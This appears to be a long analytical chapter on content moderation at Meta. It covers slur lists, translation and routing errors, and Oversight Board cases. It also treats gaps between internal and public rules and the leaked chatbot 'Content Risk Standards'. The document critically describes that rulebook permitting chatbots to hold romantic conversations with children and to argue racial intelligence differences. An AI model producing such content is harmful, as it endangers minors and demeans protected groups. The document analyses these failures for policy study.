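The lists also raise Willner's problem with the Greek user again. After the Oversight Board took up the case about Arabic words, Meta removed one of them from its Arabic list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa. The Board could not tell from Meta's explanation whether a word on one market's list was forbidden worldwide, only in posts from that market, or only for readers there. The answer could affect whether a Moroccan user may write the word in a discussion with Egyptians.

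The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) reports five wrongful removals, in Greek, Turkish, Spanish, English and Hindi. In the Turkish case, the speaker used a slur about himself or herself while walking through Berlin, so the post's country and language belonged to different markets. In the Spanish case, a user in Ecuador called a friend "cholo", which can be a slur against indigenous and mixed-race people but is often affectionate there. The Hindi video told the story of Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the nineteenth century and whose name includes a word that has been used as a slur against Dalits.

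Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) accepts that all five removals were mistakes. Two months earlier, Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) dealt with a similar mistake over a reclaimed word in Brazilian Portuguese. In these cases the word was on the slur list but an exception allowed it, so a more accurate list would not have helped much. The reviewer or the software also needed to recognise a friendly greeting or a proper name.

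### Translation, specialists and routing

Fluent reviewers can get such exceptions wrong too. In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the aim was to reclaim the words. Five moderators reviewed the post in turn, all of them fluent in Arabic, according to the Oversight Board:

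1. The first took no action.
2. The second removed the post as hate speech.
3. The third restored it on appeal.
4. The fourth removed it again after a new report.
5. The fifth upheld that removal.

Meta gave its moderators this guidance only in English. The Board recommended translating the Implementation Standards and the Known Questions into the dialects of Arabic that its moderators use, as it had earlier asked Facebook to do for Punjabi. Translating them is sensible, but the lack of a translation may not have caused the problem here. The moderators recorded no reasons, and the removal of an English-language rap battle in the 2026 group shows that the same exception can fail even when no translation is needed. Each translation is also another copy of the rules that the company has to update.

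Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and filled in an internal form, which brought in a specialist team. The Board pointed out that employees are much less likely to notice posts that are not in English or that come from accounts with few American followers.

The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) concerns a page of this kind. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991, but no country recognised it at the time of the case. Meta removed a Somali-language news page and four of its posts, which it had judged under its hateful conduct policy. According to Meta's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025), two posts covered the president's foreign policy, with captions saying that media coverage of a trip was prohibited. The other two covered an official ceremony and a political conference. Meta's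 description mentions no attack on anyone. The Board overturned all the removals and, in *Improve Safeguards for Journalism in Horn of Africa*, asked Meta to improve its appeals and its systems for preventing mistakes.

Meta tries to send each post to reviewers who know its language and region. In May 2025, a Brazilian user posted a film clip in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user had labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising in Brazilian football, and captioned the video with a monkey emoji. A fault in Meta's tools sent the post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. In a second case, a user replied to an Irish video that condemned racism. The user wrote of looking forward to "glorious fun" with monkey emojis in the street. Meta's software could not confidently identify the comment as English, so it took no action.

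Meta told the Oversight Board that it had fixed the routing fault. But human reviewers later considered both posts on appeal and left them up, although their guidance listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of comparing people to animals. Banning the emoji would not work, because the Board examined the 150 most popular public posts using it on each platform and found that most were about actual monkeys, jokes or pranks. To understand the Brazilian post, a reviewer had to know that football crowds use monkey noises and gestures to abuse Black players.

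Language can also affect how many moderation mistakes each group of users experiences. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to conduct an independent review of how it had enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It may also have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

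An employee of an outsourcing firm mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which is also the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, after copying terms from a US Treasury list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The consultancy found unintentional bias but no intentional bias. The same rules had produced unequal results because Meta had built different tools for the two languages.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examines the same problem from the users' side. The researchers asked Arabic speakers to judge deleted Facebook posts, first by the company's published rules and then by their own opinion. The participants' reading of the rules often differed from Facebook's decisions. The study does not establish whose reading was right, and because it sampled only deleted posts, it does not cover violations that Facebook missed. But it is evidence that people can understand public rules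 differently even when the rules are translated accurately.

### What the 98 percent figure covers

In its reply to the emoji decision, Meta said that its more advanced AI systems can adapt better to regional code words, slang and changing emoji meanings. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes the company as saying that these systems work "in languages spoken by 98% of people online", compared with about 80 languages before.

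That is a large increase in coverage, and a system that can read Somali is a better start than a reviewer who cannot. But the tasks Meta listed just before giving the figure were finding scams, fake celebrity accounts, sexual solicitation, stolen accounts and spoofed websites, none of which requires telling a slur from a greeting. The figure also counts people, so a Kenyan who speaks English and Kikuyu could count as covered even if the system knows only English. Nor does the figure measure accuracy, and Meta already handled Greek, Turkish, Spanish and Hindi when it made the mistakes about slurs.

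Accuracy figures for each language would answer the question better. The Oversight Board asked Meta in 2024 to publish audits that allow comparisons between languages, and in June 2026 it was still waiting for the data. European law has made Meta publish reversal rates for 24 languages, but not for Arabic, Hindi, Somali or Swahili.

### Three ways to divide the work

A platform can combine global and local instructions in several ways, and each affects consistency differently.

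| Approach | Reviewers in one country | Similar posts in different countries | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule with local word lists | Usually agree, because they look for the same words | Same answer if the lists are accurate | An outdated entry, as in Kenya |
| Separate local rules | Usually agree | Different answers by design | Nobody knows whose rules apply across a border |
| A global purpose with local judgement | Often disagree | Same aim, but less predictable answers | Reviewers apply their own values, as in Hyderabad |

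Local rules can be wrong about the place they cover, so they are not a sure fix when a global rule offends people. Scroll.in's *Facebook asks moderators in India to track posts about Kashmir, deities, tricolour* relays an Indian Express report that Facebook gave reviewers 20 signs of "locally illegal" posts. The newspaper noted that this contradicted Facebook's public position that it did not treat attacks on a religion as hate speech, even in India. NDTV reported that Facebook had apparently told Indian moderators to flag criticism of religion as illegal, although Indian law did not forbid it. An Indian user could therefore have lost a post under an unpublished rule that misstated Indian law.

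The best division probably lies between the first and third approaches. Reviewers with local knowledge should decide what a word or image means to the people who see it, then apply a common rule to decide whether the platform allows that meaning. In the Brazilian case, the missing knowledge was what a monkey signifies in football. In Hyderabad, the reviewers understood kissing but disagreed with Facebook about whether people should see it. Under this division, local knowledge would have changed the decision in the Brazilian case but not the one in Hyderabad.

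The two questions cannot always be separated. In June 2024 Kenya's national cohesion commission warned that "tugeges" was hurtful and dehumanising, while a Kenyan coalition for freedom of expression did not consider it hate speech. A platform that asks local people what a word means still has to choose whom to ask and record any disagreement among them.

### Grading "the answer is respectful" in two languages

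If an AI developer wants to apply the criterion "the answer is respectful" in German and Swedish, its purpose should be the same in both languages, perhaps "the answer does not belittle the user or treat them as less able to decide because of who they are". Each language also needs its own note on forms of address. In German, strangers normally call each other "Sie", and "du" can sound overfamiliar, while Swedes use "du" with almost everyone.

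| Answer to an adult stranger who writes politely | German | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the user "du" | Fail | Pass |
| Uses the formal pronoun, "Sie" or "ni" | Pass | Unclear: some speakers find "ni" polite and others find it cold |
| Tells a woman to ask her husband before she opens a bank account | Fail | Fail |

The last row does not depend on local opinion. The fixed purpose rules out the advice even if a grader believes it is courteous where the user lives. Without that limit, "respectful" would work like the last line of the Hyderabad list.

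Native speakers should write the local notes and their examples from scratch. An English example translated into both languages would give no guidance on pronouns, because English has only "you". Translating the answers into English before grading would also keep the grader from seeing which pronoun was used, since "du" and "Sie" both become "you".

The developer can then have bilingual graders mark 200 pairs of answers with the same content in both languages. Suppose they fail 30 German answers and 12 Swedish ones, and the German versions of those 12 also failed. If 15 of the 18 pairs that failed only in German involve "du", the local notes explain those 15. Somebody should read the other three, because the graders may be applying a stricter idea of respect in German. A model trained on those marks could become more deferential to Germans although nobody decided that it should.

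For a language without local notes, the grader can still apply the fixed purpose, but it should answer "cannot tell" when the result depends on a form of address. The notes also need a date and regular checks by speakers of different ages and regions. Swedes called strangers by title and surname until the 1960s, so a grader using a note that was correct then would now fail almost every good answer.

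## Keeping internal guidance and public rules in step

A company has to keep every translation, word list and local note consistent with what it tells its users. Drift is a growing difference between the public rules and the instructions that reviewers apply. It can begin when somebody edits the internal guidance without updating the public page, or when the company loses an internal instruction that the public page never mentioned. Users are unlikely to notice in either case, because they can read only the public page.

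### What Facebook published in 2018

In April 2018 Facebook published much of its internal guidance as a longer version of the Community Standards. Users could now read the test for credible threats and the tiers of hate speech. Monika Bickert said this would help people understand where Facebook drew its lines and let outside experts suggest improvements. Facebook also began to accept appeals over individual posts. This made the longer text more useful, because users could now read the rule they thought a reviewer had misapplied.

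Much stayed private, including the full Implementation Standards, the Known Questions and the list of dangerous people and groups. Users could read most of the bans, but they could not tell how reviewers interpreted particular words or which unpublished exceptions might apply.

The Oversight Board raised concerns about the gap between Facebook's public standards and its private guidelines when it issued its first decisions in January 2021. Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions* reports that the Board's director of administration, Thomas Hughes, and its co-chair, Michael McConnell, both thought the gap was too broad. The Board's later decisions show that such gaps can arise in several ways, and that publishing more text would close only some of them.

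### An exception that Facebook lost

Facebook listed the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and one of its founders, Abdullah Öcalan, as dangerous and removed posts that supported them. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's solitary confinement on the Turkish prison island of Imrali, Facebook wrote guidance that let users discuss the conditions in which a listed person was imprisoned. It failed to carry this guidance over when it moved to a new review system the next year. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, the guidance remained in a training annex where moderators had trouble finding it, and Facebook had not shared it across its policy team.

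In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted Öcalan's picture with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". The caption asked people to talk about ending his isolation, and suggested hunger strikes, op-eds, reading groups and memes. It did not mention the PKK or call for Öcalan's release. A moderator removed the post as a call to support Öcalan. Facebook told the user that the pandemic had left it unable to review appeals, but a second moderator reviewed the post anyway and agreed with the first.

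Facebook found the 2017 text only when its staff had to explain the removal to the Board. It restored the post in April but had not put the guidance back by the end of June.

Nobody knows how many other posts Facebook wrongly removed in those three years. The company told the Oversight Board that counting them was not technically feasible, and that it did not collect error rates for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. Ordinary audits would probably not have revealed the loss, because the auditors would have had the same incomplete guidance.

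### Public words without definitions

In October 2020 Facebook's "memory" feature prompted a user to repost a quotation from two years earlier. The post wrongly credited Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, with the claim that truth matters less than tactics and psychology. The user meant it as a remark on Donald Trump's presidency, and comments from friends suggest they understood this. Facebook removed the post.

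Facebook's public rule banned "support or praise" for dangerous individuals but defined neither word. The Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) reports that reviewers treated any quotation attributed to a listed person as support, even if the attribution was wrong, unless the user added context that made another purpose explicit. Reviewers judged the post alone, so they did not consider comments from the user's friends.

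The public rules asked users to add context when posting the symbols of a listed group but made no such request about quotations, so a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that a quotation could stand alone. One sentence about Trump might have saved the post, but the user could not have known that Facebook required it.

Facebook published definitions of "praise", "substantive support" and "representation" in June 2021. The new text still left out the internal definition of a "call to action in support", which moderators had relied on to remove the Öcalan post.

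### A public term that was too narrow

In 2021 a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of a bruised Syrian activist. People believed to be linked to the Assad regime had beaten her, but the caption invented a story in which her husband hit her because she misspelled the Arabic word for "veil" and seemed to ask him for a donkey. It concluded that she had got what she deserved. Another user reported the post three times in February 2023, and Meta closed the reports without human review.

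Meta's public rule forbade mocking a person's "serious physical injury". The guidance for moderators forbade mocking a "medical condition", which Meta defined to include serious injuries. Both versions covered the bruises, so the difference did not affect this post. But somebody who mocked a private person's epilepsy would have broken the internal rule, even though the public one did not mention illness.

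When the Oversight Board asked about the discrepancy, Meta changed the public text to "medical condition". The two texts now matched, but the Board's *Image of gender-based violence* pointed out that users might not realise the new term included injuries. Few people would describe a black eye as a medical condition. Meta had copied a term that made sense to moderators because they also had its definition. Meta promised in its own *Image of Gender Based Violence* (2023) to add the definition to the public rules.

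Meta's rules on banned symbols had a similar mismatch. Meta's internal definition of a "reference" to a dangerous group was broader than the "unclear reference" in the public policy, according to the Oversight Board's *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups*.

### When both texts leave out the same thing

The Knin cartoon, which showed Serbs as rats without naming them, led to roughly 40 mistaken decisions. The public rule banned comparisons with animals that people regard as inferior, "in written or visual form". But according to the Oversight Board, neither that rule nor the internal guidance made clear whether a post had to name the group it attacked. Comparing the two texts would therefore not have prevented the mistakes.

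Meta's staff at first assumed that a post had to identify the group explicitly, then decided that the rule also covered implicit references. The Board agreed, since nothing in the rule required a post to name the group. But the many contrary decisions by Croatian speakers are good evidence that the wording was unclear, even if Meta's final reading was better.

The problem came up again with an antisemitic cartoon that Meta left up until a user appealed to the Board, which then repeated its recommendation from the Knin case (Global Freedom of Expression, *The Case of Media conspiracy cartoon*, 2024).

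### An exception that specialists also missed

In November 2025 a large Indian news organisation posted a video that a woman had filmed on a bus. In it, the man beside her reaches under her shirt, and she confronts him. The caption praised her reaction and raised the issue of women's safety. Meta's public rules allowed such videos, as an exception, if they raised awareness, showed no nudity, did not identify the survivor and had no "entertainment or sensational context". Front-line reviewers could not apply this exception themselves.

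Human reviewers assessed the video three times, then policy specialists assessed it, and all of them judged that it broke the rules. Unlike the Knin cartoon, this post reached the people who could have applied the exception, and they decided against it. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board chose the case.

One likely reason is that Meta had not defined "sensational context" publicly or internally, as the Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) found. A specialist who looks mainly at the footage could call a filmed assault sensational whatever the caption says, while another who looks at how the news page presented it could call it sober reporting.

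The second video in the decision, from Brazil, showed a man on a bus holding his genitals through his clothes. Its text named the route and the stop where he got off. The awareness exception did not apply because it covered only non-consensual touching. Reviewers removed the video as a "creepshot", Meta's term for secretly taken images that focus on sexualised parts of the body.

The public version of Meta's creepshot rule depends on the user's purpose, while the internal version seems to depend on the post's effect. Publicly, Meta removes such images if the user shares them "with the intent to mock, sexualize or reveal the identity" of the person. Under the internal guidance, a post that condemns public masturbation still breaks the rule if it mocks, sexualises or identifies the man. Because the man's face was visible from the side, a reviewer could have thought that the video identified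 him, although the user's aim was to warn other passengers.

The Oversight Board went further and wrote that the internal guidance made removal "the only possible outcome". This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the video did not mock, sexualise or identify anyone, because the guidance it describes would not have required removing such a video. The Board's advice to align the internal guidance with the public rules is still sound.

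Meta restored both videos for adults, behind warning screens. The screens automatically stopped Meta from recommending the videos. The Board objected that this undermined an exception meant for raising awareness.

### How Meta has answered the recommendations

Meta sorts its responses to the Board's recommendations into five categories: implementing in full, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, and no further action. "In part" means Meta agrees with the overall aim and will do some related work. Meta tracks progress separately, and it can mark a recommendation "complete" after doing only part of what the Board asked for.

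The most recent count comes from the appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025.

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| All | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 | 89 |

Of the 89 entries, 21 (24 percent) were complete. The appendix covers only the recommendations on which Meta gave an update for those six months, and some entries combine several similar ones, so this isn't Meta's overall record since 2021. Policy recommendations, many of which ask for clearer public wording, had the lowest share complete, at 14 percent. Meta had only partly carried out at least six of the eight completed transparency entries.

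The Board keeps its own record of how Meta responds to its recommendations, and this does not always match Meta's account. In January 2023 the Oversight Board (2023) listed a recommendation that users should be able to appeal to a human when software removes a post for nudity. Meta had classed it as fully implemented, but the Board recorded that Meta had declined it after a feasibility study. On the definitions of "praise" and "support", Meta claimed only partial implementation, while the Board recorded that Meta had demonstrated implementation.

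A response labeled "implementing fully" can also address something other than what the Board asked for. The table compares some of the Board's requests with what Meta offered.

| What the Board asked for | What Meta offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of the search for other lost guidance | To carry out the search by the end of 2021 | A promise to publish the results |
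| A public explanation of what "support" excludes | More detailed guidance for reviewers, and a public line allowing discussion of human rights abuses | The rest of the public explanation |
| Remove mistakes caused by the lost guidance from the software's training data | Nothing, because the guidance was not among the questions that train the software | The posts that reviewers had misjudged without it |
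| State that the hate speech rule covers implicit references to groups | To remove implicit hate speech if a reviewer escalates it and the user's intent is clear | Whether a post has to name the group |
| Report how many posts governments ask Meta to remove under its own rules | Reports covering the European Union and Turkey | Comparable figures for other countries |

Facebook's (2021) reply about training data is the least convincing. Facebook said that moderators answer guiding questions about each post, and that their answers help teach its software to recognise violations. The lost guidance was in a separate set of resources, so Facebook concluded that its absence had not affected the software. But a moderator without the guidance could answer a guiding question about support incorrectly, and that answer would become training data. Such posts may have been too rare to matter, but Facebook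 did not say so.

Meta's reply on the Knin cartoon, in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Video of an Edited Cartoon*, gave two examples of ambiguous posts. One puts a picture of Hitler with German children beside a picture of Angela Merkel with Syrian refugees, captioned "Germany then vs. Germany now". Viewers can see who the refugees are but have to guess what the user thinks of them. The Knin cartoon, by contrast, showed obvious contempt but didn't name its target. A rule about unclear intent doesn't help a reviewer decide whether rats from Knin count as Serbs. Escalation didn't help either, because nobody escalated the cartoon.

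Meta openly rejected some recommendations. In June 2025 it declined to reverse its default on posts that may refer to all migrants or only some of them. In March 2024, on another question about indirect references, it declined to tell reviewers that a flag representing a gender identity stands for people with that identity.

Meta has also made improvements. It agreed to restore the Öcalan guidance within two weeks and to train moderators on it, and it has added a definition of "illegal voting" to its public rules. The Board also wants every Community Standard to have a section that lists its exceptions, which would do more than any single definition. In July 2024, Meta began assessing whether this was feasible, and it had not finished by June 2026.

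### Which parts of a rulebook can stay private

Meta's main argument for secrecy is that people who know the detailed rules will find ways around them. In Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*, the company promised to define "praise" and "support", but said it first had to make sure the definitions would not help "bad actors". This is a serious concern for some rules. If users know that a threat counts only if it includes a target and two other details, they can name the target and the place and leave out the rest.

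The risk that users will evade published rules is a weaker reason for hiding the Öcalan exception than for hiding some other guidance. Someone who reads the exception and writes about solitary confinement instead of praising the PKK is doing what Facebook wanted to allow. A platform deciding whether to publish guidance can ask whether a user who complies with the text could still cause the harm that the rule exists to prevent.

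Exceptions based on purpose fall between these two examples. A user could add "for awareness" to a humiliating video and hope the exception applies. The Oversight Board worried about this because shocking videos attract viewers and can earn money for whoever posts them. But hiding an exception that depends on what users write stops honest people from using it. Facebook's rule on quotations required users to explain themselves, so while it was hidden it could help only those who happened to do so.

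A more practical objection to publishing everything is length. Few people would read eighty pages of rules before posting a photograph, and the company would have another long text to update. But a user whose post has been removed needs only the paragraph that the reviewer applied, and the removal notice could link to it. Facebook did not even tell the user who posted the Goebbels quotation which Community Standard the post had broken.

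Safety is a reason for secrecy mainly when it comes to lists. Facebook said that naming the people and groups on its list might put its staff at risk and make it harder to keep up with opponents who change their tactics. A violent group with members near a company office might well retaliate. But Facebook would have endangered nobody by revealing that the list included the Nazi party, which it had listed since 2009. The Board had asked for at least a few examples, and Facebook could have given historical ones. Meta has since agreed to link to the US government's public lists of terrorist groups, which gives users much of the information without revealing the company's own choices.

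The Board's first argument for publishing internal guidance is that users need fair notice of the rules. Human rights law requires restrictions on speech to be clear and accessible so that people can adjust what they say. That law binds states, but Meta has committed to the UN principles on business and human rights. Even people who reject the comparison with a state should accept that it is unfair to penalise users for omitting an explanation that no published rule required.

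Its second argument is that outsiders can find mistakes. The Oversight Board believes that Facebook might have discovered the lost guidance much sooner if the exception had been public, because users could have quoted it in their appeals. This is plausible, but the case supports publication less than it first appears to, because the user who exposed the mistake had never seen the exception either. Facebook found it because an outside body made the company explain one decision in writing. Publication lets more people object, but someone at the company still has to read the objections.

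These arguments apply differently to each part of a rulebook.

| Part | Best reason to keep it private | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of words in the public rules | Users may choose wording that just avoids them | Publish |
| Exceptions that depend on what the user writes | Insincere captions | Publish, and check the whole post |
| Exact thresholds, such as the number of details in a threat | Users can stop just short of them | Publish the purpose and the main factors |
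| Names of dangerous groups | Risk to staff | Publish examples and names that governments have already made public |
| Worked examples | Length | Publish those that settle a disputed meaning |

If Facebook loses or misapplies a private threshold, no user can point this out, so the private parts of a rulebook need more outside review than the public ones.

### Tracing each criterion to a public sentence

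An AI developer can look for the same gaps by listing its internal criteria beside its published behavior specification. For each criterion, somebody writes down the public sentence that it interprets. They then go through the specification in the other direction and look for sentences that no criterion covers. A small part of the result might look like this:

| Internal criterion | Public sentence | Next step |
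|---|---|---|
| The answer does not praise a terrorist group | "The model does not praise terrorist groups" | None |
| The answer does not quote a terrorist leader without criticism | The same sentence | Find out whether readers expect this |
| The answer does not name a prisoner's lawyer | None | Publish a basis for it, record why it is private, or delete it |
| None | "The model can discuss how prisons treat convicted terrorists" | Write a criterion that fails an unjustified refusal |

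The criterion on quotations resembles the rule that caught the Goebbels post. To check it, the developer could find ten people who have never seen the criterion and show them the public sentence and an answer that quotes a terrorist leader in a history lesson. If eight of them think the answer is acceptable, the developer should narrow the criterion or explain it publicly. The same test would also reveal terms, such as "medical condition", that can appear in both texts and still mislead readers.

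Some criteria should have no detailed public version. For example, a criterion that lists the ingredients an answer must not combine could serve as a recipe. The developer can publish the general rule, that the model does not help people make explosives, and record why the list is private. Someone outside the team that wrote the list should review it, and the reason for keeping it private, at least once a year.

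The developer has to repeat the comparison whenever it moves its criteria to a new system. Tracing each criterion to a sentence in the public rules would not have found the Öcalan exception after 2018, because it was missing from both the working guidance and the public rules. Only a comparison with the old system would have revealed the loss. Before a move, the developer should save a complete list of criteria, exceptions and examples, and afterwards check that each one appears in what graders receive. Facebook's guidance still existed, but in an annex that the reviewer in the case could not open.

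For each exception, the developer can also save two test answers, one that passes only because of the exception and one that falls just outside it. Sixty exceptions would need 120 answers, which a model could regrade in minutes. If an answer about a terrorist's prison conditions passed before the move and fails afterwards, the exception has probably been lost, even if the file containing it still exists.

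The developer can then use the version number on each mark to find every answer that graders marked while the exception was missing, and regrade those answers before training on them.

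## Writing the same kind of rulebook for chatbots

Meta has written a rulebook for its chatbots that looks much like the ones it gives to moderators. Reuters revealed it on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Meta confirmed that the document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was authentic. It covered the company's general assistant, Meta AI, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

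Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters report in full. Meta's standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* describes the format as sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers and the reasoning behind them.

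### What "acceptable" means in training

Meta's rules for violent pictures relied on observable features, as Facebook's 2012 rules on gore had. A user who asked for "kids fighting" could get a picture of a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic one of a girl impaling another girl. Pictures of an old man being hurt could show punches and kicks, but not death or gore.

Other entries had no counterpart in moderation. A reviewer can keep, remove or escalate a topless picture of Taylor Swift, but a chatbot asked to make one can draw something else, and Meta suggested Swift holding an enormous fish.

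The meaning of "acceptable" matters because a chatbot has so many possible answers. Under the standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That distinction works in moderation, where an acceptable post stays up whether or not the platform likes it, but it can disappear in training.

Suppose a developer gives every acceptable answer 1 point and adds up to 1 more for how much users like it. A teenager writes something flirtatious. Changing the subject is acceptable and gets 0.3 from users, for a total of 1.3. If flirting back is also acceptable and gets 0.7, for a total of 1.7, training favours flirting even though nobody called it preferable. Meta has not disclosed how it used its marks in training, but any developer that combines a pass mark with a measure of popularity has this problem.

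### Two entries as pieces of drafting

One entry let the chatbots hold romantic conversations with children and comment on a child's attractiveness. The chatbots could not describe sexual acts to a child or call a child under 13 sexually desirable. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* describes one sample in which the user was a high school student and the acceptable answer had the chatbot speak as the student's romantic partner.

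Under this entry, the grader judges only how far the conversation goes, not whether a chatbot should speak to a child as a romantic partner at all, because the opening permission already allows it. A grader who followed the entry carefully would therefore have passed the answers that later caused the scandal.

The age limit is a separate mistake. Thirteen is the minimum age for an account on Meta's platforms, and US privacy law restricts the collection of data from younger children. It is a reasonable cutoff for sign-ups, but it has little to do with whether an adult-sounding chatbot may call a child desirable. A ban that stops at 13 may also lead graders to infer that the same answer is fine for a 14-year-old. Other pages may have ruled that out, but a grader looking up this entry might not have read them.

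The second entry concerned race. Meta prohibited its assistant from using hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". The assistant could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It still could not dehumanize people on the same basis, for instance by comparing them to monkeys.

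Facebook had drawn a similar line in 2017, when its rules allowed posts to degrade migrants but not dehumanise them, a compromise over how much of a political argument to restrict. The chatbot entry extended that line to every protected characteristic, and was apparently looser than Meta's rules for users. The January 2025 training material required reviewers to remove "Lesbians are so stupid". Meta's moderators might have removed the assistant's paragraph about race if a user had posted it on Facebook.

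The line is easy to apply, since a grader only has to check whether the response mentions animals. But the acceptable sample opened by insulting the intelligence of a whole race, then cited a difference in average IQ scores as support. The sample is also hard to reconcile with another entry, which let the assistant write false content only if it said the content was untrue. Meta's example for that entry was an invented article about a British royal's health. The race sample, as Engadget quotes it, had no such disclaimer. Either whoever wrote it believed the claim, or nobody had compared the two entries.

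### Meta's defence

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised content about children and sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. Meta told Engadget that teams "grappling with different hypothetical scenarios" had written the passages as notes and annotations, separate from the policies. Meta removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the new version.

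Some of this is plausible. A document with hundreds of examples will contain mistakes, and outsiders have not seen the policies that the examples allegedly contradicted. But the document permitted romantic talk in a general statement, which the samples only illustrated, and three departments had approved the document. Contractors used it to decide what was acceptable. If an example contradicts a policy and nobody has said which takes precedence, a grader will probably follow the example, because it looks more like the answer being graded.

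Court documents made public in January 2026 make it less likely that the entry was a stray note. New Mexico had sued Meta over harm to children, and Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported the state's allegation that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. According to Storyboard18, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote in January 2024 that making romantic characters for adults that represented minors was not "advisable or defensible".

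Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, and the state chose which ones to quote. The messages don't show who drafted the entry on children, but they do suggest that people at Meta disagreed about where the limits should be. Editing the examples could not settle that disagreement, because it was about values.

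### From a leaked entry to a court order

Senator Edward Markey responded to the report by repeating a 2023 request that Meta keep minors off its chatbots altogether. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked Meta and five other companies how they develop and approve AI characters, according to ETCentric's *Meta Bolsters Parental Controls for AI in Wake of FTC Inquiry*.

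In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters, though not the general assistant (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026, in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), the company paused teenagers' access to its existing AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that the new characters would keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. A list of permitted topics is simpler than a scale of romantic language, but a conversation about sport can still turn flirtatious.

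New Mexico's case went to trial in February. A jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties, and in August a judge added $567 million and a list of required changes. The case was mostly about Facebook and Instagram, and the sums are not a penalty for the chatbot standards. But the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also orders Meta to "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The judge remarked that Meta had expressed "exasperated surprise" that teenagers misused its chatbots, even though it had spent much of the trial describing how they get around its safety tools.

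The order corrects both faults in Meta's entry. It sets the age at 18 and forbids romantic interaction of any degree. When Meta believes that a user is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as under 18.

The judge wanted "objective, identifiable requirements" and rejected some of the state's other requests as vague, but somebody will still have to define "romantic". A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot for help with a Valentine's card is not in a romantic interaction with it, but one who asks it to play Romeo to their Juliet may be. The order also bars adults from using a chatbot in a way that "simulates or discusses" a romantic interaction with someone under 18. Read literally, that covers a father who asks how to talk to his daughter about her first boyfriend.

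A grader could more easily apply a criterion about the role the chatbot plays: "if the user is or may be under 18, the chatbot does not speak as the user's romantic partner or express attraction to the user". The Valentine's card passes and playing Romeo fails, though a drama teacher might want that allowed. The father's question needs no exception, because the chatbot plays no romantic role in answering it. A second criterion would have to prohibit the chatbot from playing a minor in a romance with an adult.

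The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and Meta has said it will appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle with 51 other attorneys general. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement lacked his state's direct ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). According to Whitford and Miller (2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*), chatbot companies will probably face more pressure from the states.

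### Hosting speech and producing it

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would let its chatbots generate some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. A platform allowing a user to post something troubling is different from the platform producing it. She said there were no legal answers yet, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

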